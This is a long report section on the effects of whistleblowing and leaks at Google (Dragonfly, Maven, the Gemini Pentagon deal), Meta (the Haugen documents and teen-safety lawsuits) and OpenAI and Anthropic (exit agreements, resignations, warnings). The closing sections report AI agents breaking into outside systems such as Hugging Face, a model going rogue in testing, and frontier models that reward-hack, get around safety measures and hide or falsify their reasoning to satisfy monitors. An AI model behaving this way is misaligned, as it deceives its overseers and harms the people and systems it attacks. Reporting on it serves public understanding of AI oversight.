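Google's procedures required privacy staff to review any analysis of people's searches, but nobody had told them about this one. They learned of it from The Intercept's reporting in August and confronted the executives in charge. The engineers then lost permission to use the data and switched to queries from Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. These queries differed too much from searches made in China for the team to refine the results. By December, several groups of engineers had moved to other projects.

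The privacy team had a power that the Maven petitioners lacked, because Google's rules required the team's review. Its complaint was also easy to check, because it concerned whether the team had reviewed the data. But without the leak, the team would not have known there was anything to review. The press could not itself stop Dragonfly or Theranos's tests, but its reporting on Dragonfly reached people inside Google who could stop the project. This account depends on anonymous sources, and Google did not comment on it.

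### Pressure from Washington

Dragonfly also had powerful critics outside Google. Gallagher (2018) reported in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* that Vice President Mike Pence had called on the company in early October 2018 to end the project immediately, and that senators and human rights groups had also objected. Hundreds of employees published a letter against it on 27 November, according to Gallagher's list of his own stories, *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018). Pichai told Congress on 11 December that there were no plans to launch "right now", but he would not rule out a launch.

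The effects of these pressures are hard to separate. The loss of the data explains why engineering work stalled. But senior managers could have overruled the privacy team if they had still wanted to launch in early 2019, and political opposition probably helps explain why they didn't. Google would also have needed the Chinese government's consent, and there is no public sign that it had this. The leak came before nearly all of this pressure, though, and critics had to know about the project before they could object to it.

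It is also unclear when Dragonfly ended. In March 2019 Google insiders said they had seen about 900 changes to its code between December and February, TechSpot (2019) reported. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation". *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from the senator's office, reports that Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 July that the company had "terminated" the project. The Independent reported that hours earlier President Trump had said he would "take a look" at investigating Google for treason over alleged Chinese infiltration. Google therefore had reason to be clear about China that day. It is not known to have revived the project.

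### What became of Maven

Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. PBS News Hour noted at the time that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could now compete for the work again. Maven's central product is now the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes it as a platform that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

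By then the United States was using it in a war with Iran that had begun on 28 February. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month. One deadly strike hit a school in Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported one Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

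The 2018 protesters had warned about this kind of use, though Google's object detector was much more limited than Palantir's platform. Google said in 2018 that this earlier technology was "intended to save lives". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it, although other changes in the campaign could have contributed.

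Google's exit may have slowed Maven for a while, but it probably made little difference to people living under the drones, because the Pentagon still wanted the software and had other suppliers. Hudson points out that the Pentagon also has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after a strike gravely harms civilians. Dragonfly was harder to hand to another company because it relied on Google's search engine, but users in China already had censored search from Baidu.

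### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, Fortune (2025) reported. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. No regulator or court had to approve the change, and Google has not restored the pledges.

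In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids either company to shut down its services or deny them to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military uses. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the contract's terms among the ways that organisations protect themselves from outside pressure. Google could let the Maven contract expire, but giving in to a petition against Nimbus might require it to break the contract. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) cites a CNN report in which organisers said Google fired 50 employees after protests against Nimbus in April 2024.

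### The protests of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) said this language places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses.

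Close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but Google signed it. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied over lunch with the senior scientist Jeff Dean, who had voiced reservations about AI for autonomous weapons during the Maven dispute. Turner also approached the chief executive directly and proposed a framework for such deals, which was not evaluated.

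Several employees resigned, including a Google director who left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch and engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori resigned over current military contracts rather than fears of a future catastrophe. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no veto over that use, according to Wang (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

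| | Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 1,000 by May |
| Known resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | At least four by late October |
| Other companies | Several wanted the same work | Seven signed similar agreements |
| Google's response | Let the contract lapse and published a weapons pledge | Kept the contract and defended it to staff |

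Part of the explanation is that organising became harder. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards. Layoffs had also made employees less secure. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the 2026 deal because Google had never clearly told them.

Google also had more to lose by refusing this time. After the AI company Anthropic turned down similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. There was also more money available, with $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2026 US defence budget, according to The Next Web, while Google's share of Maven had been $15 million. And Google could point out that its competitors had agreed to the same thing.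 EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, named eight companies in its announcement of 1 May.

Some employees had doubted from the start that protest could protect the public for long. In 2018, two of them circulated the letter against Dragonfly, warning that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", which Belfield quotes in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In 2026, Liguori won a concession for employees, though not one about the military. She had told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life, and Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

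## Facebook and Meta: leaked research, hearings and lawsuits

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021), copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. They included the company's research on how Instagram, its photo-sharing app, affected teenagers. Google's employees had opposed two projects that their company could drop at little cost, whereas Haugen's documents concerned products that earned Facebook nearly all its money, and no agency licensed them. Hearings followed within weeks, and the company paused a project, but limits on teenagers' use of Instagram took five years and a series of lawsuits. The leak also seems to have made the company more careful about what its researchers studied and wrote down.

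### What Haugen copied and who received it

According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, Haugen first contacted a lawyer at the legal charity Whistleblower Aid, who helped her obtain federal whistleblower protection and plan the release of the documents. She then gave them to the Wall Street Journal, to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Journal began publishing its "Facebook Files" series in September 2021. A group of 17 American news organisations later reviewed redacted copies of the documents given to Congress, CBS News reported. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

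The best-known documents came from a 2020 slideshow about Instagram and teenage girls, which summarised focus groups and surveys. Context's *How leaked Facebook documents propelled social media lawsuits* describes slides stating that Instagram made body issues worse for one in three teenage girls, and that 13% of girls reported stronger suicidal thoughts and impulses to harm themselves after using it.

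Facebook objected that some of the research drew on just 40 teenagers, and that the first figure covered only girls who had reported earlier problems. If half the girls surveyed had such problems, and Instagram made nothing worse for the rest, the figure for all girls would fall to about one in six. Surveys like these also record what girls believe Instagram did to them, which may differ from its actual effect. Meta later cited research with a figure below 13%.

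Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told Congress that eight in ten young people described their experience as neutral or positive. Many could still have been harmed. Instagram had about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico alone, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and two in ten of them would be about 36,000 teenagers.

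Anyone could compare the slides with what Facebook had told the public, and plaintiffs in the later lawsuits relied heavily on that comparison. The slides alone were not enough to confirm that Instagram damaged girls' health.

### What changed in the first years

On 27 September 2021, about two weeks after the Journal's series began and while Haugen was still anonymous, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. The timing suggests that the leak probably prompted the pause, though the plan was already difficult to defend, and 44 attorneys general had asked the company in May to abandon it. Facebook also gave up little by pausing, because the product did not exist yet. There is no public sign that the company has revived it.

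Facebook also changed a product already in use. On a discussion board that was later leaked, one researcher estimated that 70% of reported "adult/minor exploitation" could be traced to People You May Know, the feature that recommends friends. A colleague suggested disabling it for children. After the documents became public, Facebook stopped recommending children's accounts to adults, Context reported.

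Congress held hearings but had more trouble passing laws. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Another bill to give outside researchers access to platforms' data got no vote in either chamber in those years.

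European lawmakers moved faster. A committee of Britain's Parliament questioned Haugen in October 2021 and cited her evidence in its report on the draft Online Safety Bill, which became law in 2023. She also spoke to the European Parliament while it was considering the Digital Services Act, which was adopted in 2022 and gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms. Haugen may have helped to strengthen both laws, but both had been proposed before she went public. Britain had published its draft in May 2021, and the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020.

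### The SEC complaints

Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Each accused Facebook of misleading investors through false statements or omissions, as Just Security explains. The first, which was five pages long, was about harm to children. The complaints were an indirect way to protect teenagers, because the SEC can fine a company for deceiving its shareholders but has no authority over how Instagram treats its users.

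When the complaints became public, the SEC did not immediately say whether it would act, the Press Herald reported. Five years later there is no public sign of a charge. SEC investigations are confidential, so its staff may have looked into the complaints and closed the matter.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have been a more natural recipient, but it has no comprehensive programme to protect and reward whistleblowers. On 9 October 2026, as a film about Haugen opened in cinemas, three members of the House introduced a bill to create one, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees who tell the FTC about violations of consumer protection or antitrust law. Unlike bills written for AI workers, it would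 cover every industry the FTC polices, but it would still not protect employees who report dangers that are lawful.

### From the leak to the courtroom

A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram after the Journal's reports, and many states sued Meta in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Families and school districts also sued, quoting Haugen's documents to argue that Meta knew of the harm and should have warned parents.

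Most of the documents that juries saw in 2026 seem to have come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. The New Mexico judgment cites internal Meta presentations from August 2022 and June 2023, after Haugen had left. According to the 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of "problematic use". An internal chat from October 2020 attributed 80% of "violating adult/minor connections" to People You May Know, close to the 70% in Haugen's papers.

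The leak still helped lawyers get this material. Daily Journal's *Investigators mine a Meta whistleblower's 2021 disclosures to build discovery roadmaps* describes investigators using the papers to decide what to ask for. A lawyer who knows a study exists can demand the study, its drafts and the emails about it, rather than make a vague request that the company can resist. In June 2026 a federal judge indicated that the states could use internal documents at trial, despite Meta's objections, according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026).

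| Plaintiff | Result in 2026 | What Meta did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 20-year-old woman, in Los Angeles | In March a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million | Appealed |
| New Mexico | $375 million from a jury in March; $567 million and new safety measures from a judge in August | Said it would appeal |
| 29 states, in federal court in Oakland | Settlement of up to $17 billion in August, in the trial's second week | Agreed to change its apps |

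In Los Angeles, the woman's lawyers showed the jury a document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* reported that another document found 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age is 13. The companies argued that nobody can blame an app for something as complex as a person's mental health.

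New Mexico had more evidence of its own. State agents had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, Newsday reported. Haugen did not testify, but jurors asked whether they would see what she had leaked (Hughes, 2026, *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*). The jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The findings concerned what Meta had told young people and what it had left out, so internal studies were directly relevant.

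Arturo Béjar, who had run a safety engineering team at Facebook and later advised Instagram, testified in New Mexico and Oakland. He told the Oakland jury that Meta's own studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

The leak probably had its largest effect on when the states began to investigate. Parents and doctors already worried about Instagram, so lawsuits might well have come without Haugen. But a plaintiff needs specific allegations to reach discovery, and her papers supplied them. The leak's effect on the verdicts is less certain, because the juries also had documents she never saw, undercover evidence in New Mexico, and testimony from other former employees.

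### What the settlement changes

Under the Oakland settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes from minors, ban cosmetic surgery filters for them, and offer them a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and may take concerns to the states. The judge approved the agreement within hours. Meta continued to deny the allegations.

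That counts as added oversight on this report's scale, and a court can enforce it. The payments would average at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the restrictions on use may matter more to the company than the money. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, the restrictions tighten and the daily limit falls to one hour. This condition eases Meta's worry that teenagers would move to a rival.

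The restrictions only help if Meta can tell who is under 18. Many teenagers lie about their age, and the settlement requires "robust" measures to detect them but doesn't guarantee that these will work. The New Mexico order is narrower, covering only children in that state, and it gives Meta no deadline for introducing the required features, Education Week (2026) reported.

Similar lawsuits continued after the settlement. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta settled with another teenage plaintiff in October, during her trial.

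### Research after the leak

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees told Congress and federal regulators that the company had suppressed research on children's safety. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, testified in the Senate.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes the controls that followed Haugen's disclosure. Researchers studying sensitive subjects had to show their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. Managers closed off internal discussion groups, which made it harder for teams to share findings. Sattizahn also said that Meta vetoed topics and survey questions, softened finished reports and had some recordings and notes destroyed.

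His survey found that 44% of headset users had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. That figure makes the harm seem more severe than it was, because it includes rudeness, which 39% reported. But 23% of women and 9% of men reported verbal sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to have. When his team learned in Germany that adults were asking underage users for nude photographs and sex acts, the company told him to erase the evidence.

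Savage (2025) said in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced in virtual reality. She had seen and heard of children being bullied, groped and solicited, but could not say how many because the company would not let her measure it. She could offer only her own observations and reports from families, without percentages like those Haugen gave the press. She credited Haugen with one improvement, saying that Instagram made educating parents a priority only after 2021.

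Meta denied the allegations and said that the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. That count does not settle the dispute, because Sattizahn and Savage mainly complained about limits on what they could ask and report in their studies.

Court records support part of their account. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., examined four sets of messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers because of legal risk. The judge found probable cause that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability,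 but she did not decide whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

Judges have disagreed about such material. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the same exception to lawyer-client secrecy did not cover certain Meta research documents. In July the D.C. appeals court let the earlier ruling there stand.

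The Oakland trial produced the clearest link to Haugen. In a chat on 7 July 2023, Instagram staff complained that lawyers were cutting figures from slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to one figure, teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the rate of adults. An employee explained that the edits were "to avoid more facebook files", MLex (2026) reported. Mosseri testified that he had not known about this and had never asked for less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, said that his team put data cut from the beginning of the deck back in later. He also said that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

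The chat is good evidence that staff connected the edits with the leak, but the employee was guessing at the lawyers' motive. By July 2023 Meta also faced private lawsuits and the states' investigation, which would make any company's lawyers cautious. Those lawsuits had drawn on Haugen's papers, so the effect of the leak is hard to separate from the effect of the legal pressure.

Meta may also have stopped unfavorable research before Haugen left. In a 2020 project called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people deactivated Facebook. School districts suing Meta allege that the company found causal evidence of harm to mental health and shut the project down, according to a Reuters report reproduced by Tech Oversight (2025). Meta said that the study's method was flawed. If the allegation is true, the leak probably strengthened Meta's existing habit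 of stopping such research.

No rule required Meta to run any of these studies, so it could reduce its legal risk by not surveying teenagers. Millstone's operators, by contrast, had to record when they moved fuel, so the evidence existed whether or not the company wanted it. The settlement's auditor can demand access to what Meta knows, but will learn less if Meta has stopped doing this research.

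### The chatbot rules

Meta responded much faster to a leak in August 2025. Reuters had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document on what the company's AI chatbots could say. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the Reuters text published by Dawn, reported that the document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to give false medical information. *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the document treated a reply describing a child's body as "a work of art" as acceptable.

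Reuters sent Meta questions early in August. By the time the story ran on 14 August, Meta had confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples about children erroneous and deleted them. Other passages that Reuters had asked about were still there. The next day Senator Josh Hawley demanded the company's records, complaining that Meta had made retractions only after the content came to light (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*).

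The leak almost certainly caused the deletion. Anyone could read the text, Meta could not plausibly defend it, and the company lost nothing by removing it. But changing a rulebook does not by itself change what a chatbot says to a 13-year-old. At the end of August Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

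The suspension has more than one likely cause. The New Mexico trial was about to begin, and the FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. In the trial's second phase, an expert testified about sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and users under 18. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reported that the judge's August order requires chatbot safeguards, so Meta could not loosen them again in that state by changing its internal policy alone.

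## OpenAI and Anthropic: open letters, resignations and anonymous warnings

Haugen left Facebook with tens of thousands of documents. Most of the employees who have warned about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, published none. They fear that the companies will soon build AI systems that nobody can control, a prediction that leaked documents could not confirm. Even so, in September 2026 the heads of both companies called for a slowdown within days of one researcher's resignation. An earlier dispute over the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff led to a smaller change, but the cause of that change is much clearer.

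### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, and part of his job was to forecast the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over time. Under its exit papers, departing employees would lose even their vested equity unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and they could not disclose that promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

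The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation papers for the company's equity scheme, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and was releasing most of them from the promise.

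This disclosure revealed a new fact that anyone with a copy of the papers could check. The press report almost certainly caused OpenAI to drop the clause, which was in the exit papers before the report and which OpenAI gave up within six days. OpenAI was also under pressure that week from Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling future AI systems. He resigned and complained publicly that safety had lost out to products, but he was not complaining about the exit papers. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the clause, since it said it had never enforced it.

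Dropping the clause did not affect how OpenAI trained or tested its models, so on this report's scale of outcomes the activity continued unchanged. But the change probably made later warnings easier. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, still held OpenAI equity when he accused the company of recklessness. Under the old terms, he might have lost that equity for criticizing the company.

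### The open letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter made four demands of AI companies:

1. They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
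3. They should support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter came out. In response to the second, it said it already had an anonymous hotline, but a company hotline does not reach a regulator or an outside expert. It later published its internal policy on raising concerns. It is hard to measure whether a company has met the third. The fourth would require the most of companies, because it would let employees decide when to break confidentiality, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind is known to have accepted it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI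 defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

The letter revealed little that Vox had not already reported. Its main contribution was its objection to whistleblower laws that focus on illegal conduct. Legislators have since taken up that argument. Sayidali and colleagues use the letter to support a federal bill that would protect reports of danger from AI even when no one has broken a law. It is hard to say how much the letter influenced the bill, because OpenAI's exit papers had already caused a scandal.

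In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to government whistleblower rewards and get its permission before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from contacting the agency, so officials could check the agreements against an existing rule. OpenAI said that its policies protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC charge over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC could have penalized OpenAI for the agreements, but, as with Haugen's complaints, it had no authority over the company's technology.

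### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, aged 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake.

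The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told the news site that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there vested. Sceptics often suspect that people call AI dangerous to advertise how powerful it is, but Coxon is more credible on this point because he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. His remaining stake was in OpenAI, which he was also attacking.

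He disclosed very little about events inside either company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. He also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is evidence that his colleagues are sincere, which outsiders often doubt. But he acknowledged that industry leaders had already said publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

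Congress reacted quickly. Four days before the resignation, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) had described politicians as busy with other things, although both companies had admitted during the summer that their models had broken into outside systems. By 10 September senators were calling for new rules (*US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, Business Standard, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach that week, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connects his decision to Coxon's concerns. On 15 September Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for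 a vote on their AI bill (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender, 2026).

Congress would have done some of this without Coxon's post. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, so activity was likely to pick up in the middle of the month. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) had already published a letter on 10 August urging the Speaker of the House to hold hearings with AI chief executives because of the break-ins. But Hawley opened his investigation before the recess ended, about seven weeks after the breach and within days of Coxon's post. The breach gave him grounds to investigate, and the post probably made him act sooner.

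### What prompted the calls for a slowdown

Later in the week that Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but warned that rivals might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly supported voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

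Executives had been considering the idea before Coxon resigned, although the timing of these statements suggests that he prompted them. He cannot have caused the companies' earlier actions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials earlier in the summer, and that OpenAI had already paused some training runs. PBS reported that both companies had also paused some evaluations after the break-ins.

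There were other triggers in early September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its earlier models, and Irwin reported that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that executives had known for weeks without saying so. Siddiqui attributes OpenAI's change of tone to both the resignations and the security disclosures.

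The security incidents probably explain why the executives were willing to slow down at all, and the 2026 resignation why several of them said so in the same few days. Kokotajlo resigned over similar fears in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the exit papers, and published a letter with 12 others. No leading chief executive responded by calling for a slowdown. By 2026 the models were far more capable and had broken into real companies' systems, which made the same fear easier to believe.

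Kokotajlo told senators on 30 September that the executives "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He suggested testing this by seeing whether progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic actually slows. He also proposed cutting the share of computing power that the two companies devote to AI research and development from about half to perhaps 10%. Izaguirre reported that at the end of September President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely lets the companies police themselves.

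### Testimony in Washington and New York

Coxon's public testimony was to the New York City Council. The former laboratory employee who testified to the Senate that autumn was Kokotajlo, from OpenAI. He appeared on 30 September before a subcommittee chaired by Hawley. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names no Anthropic insider among the witnesses. Altman declined an invitation.

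Most of the new detail at the Senate hearing came from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the breach. Kokotajlo mainly offered forecasts. He estimated about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and argued that people would then depend on the AI systems' own explanations to know what was happening. As evidence, he cited Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had publicly written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more.

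The New York hearing followed on 5 October. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", possibly ending in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

Coxon and Turner made more specific claims at the hearing. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Selsam's statement makes this more believable, at least for OpenAI. Turner said he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

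The companies' representatives did not deny that the danger was real. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. She added that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation". OpenAI had said in September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

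The Council was weighing ten AI bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines from companies that break the law. A city can question executives and regulate the local use of AI products, but it has little power over training runs elsewhere. SpaceXAI did not attend, despite a subpoena.

### Robinson's essay

In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He described his former colleagues as smart and well-intentioned, but argued that this method inevitably led to failures, which were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

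That failure was already public, so the essay's main contribution was Robinson's judgement about what it meant. The judgement has some value because a company can learn from mistakes only if it survives and notices them, and Robinson, having worked on transparency, would have had a good view of what OpenAI noticed. But Robinson called for much stronger safeguards without showing that OpenAI had broken a particular rule. No change at the company is known to have followed, though any effect would be hard to find because the essay appeared while OpenAI was dealing with several other critics.

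### The anonymous warnings of November

On 24 November Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

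The sources described two technical problems. Companies improve their models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on models writing out their reasoning, so that a monitor can spot a bad plan before the model acts on it. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy the monitor.

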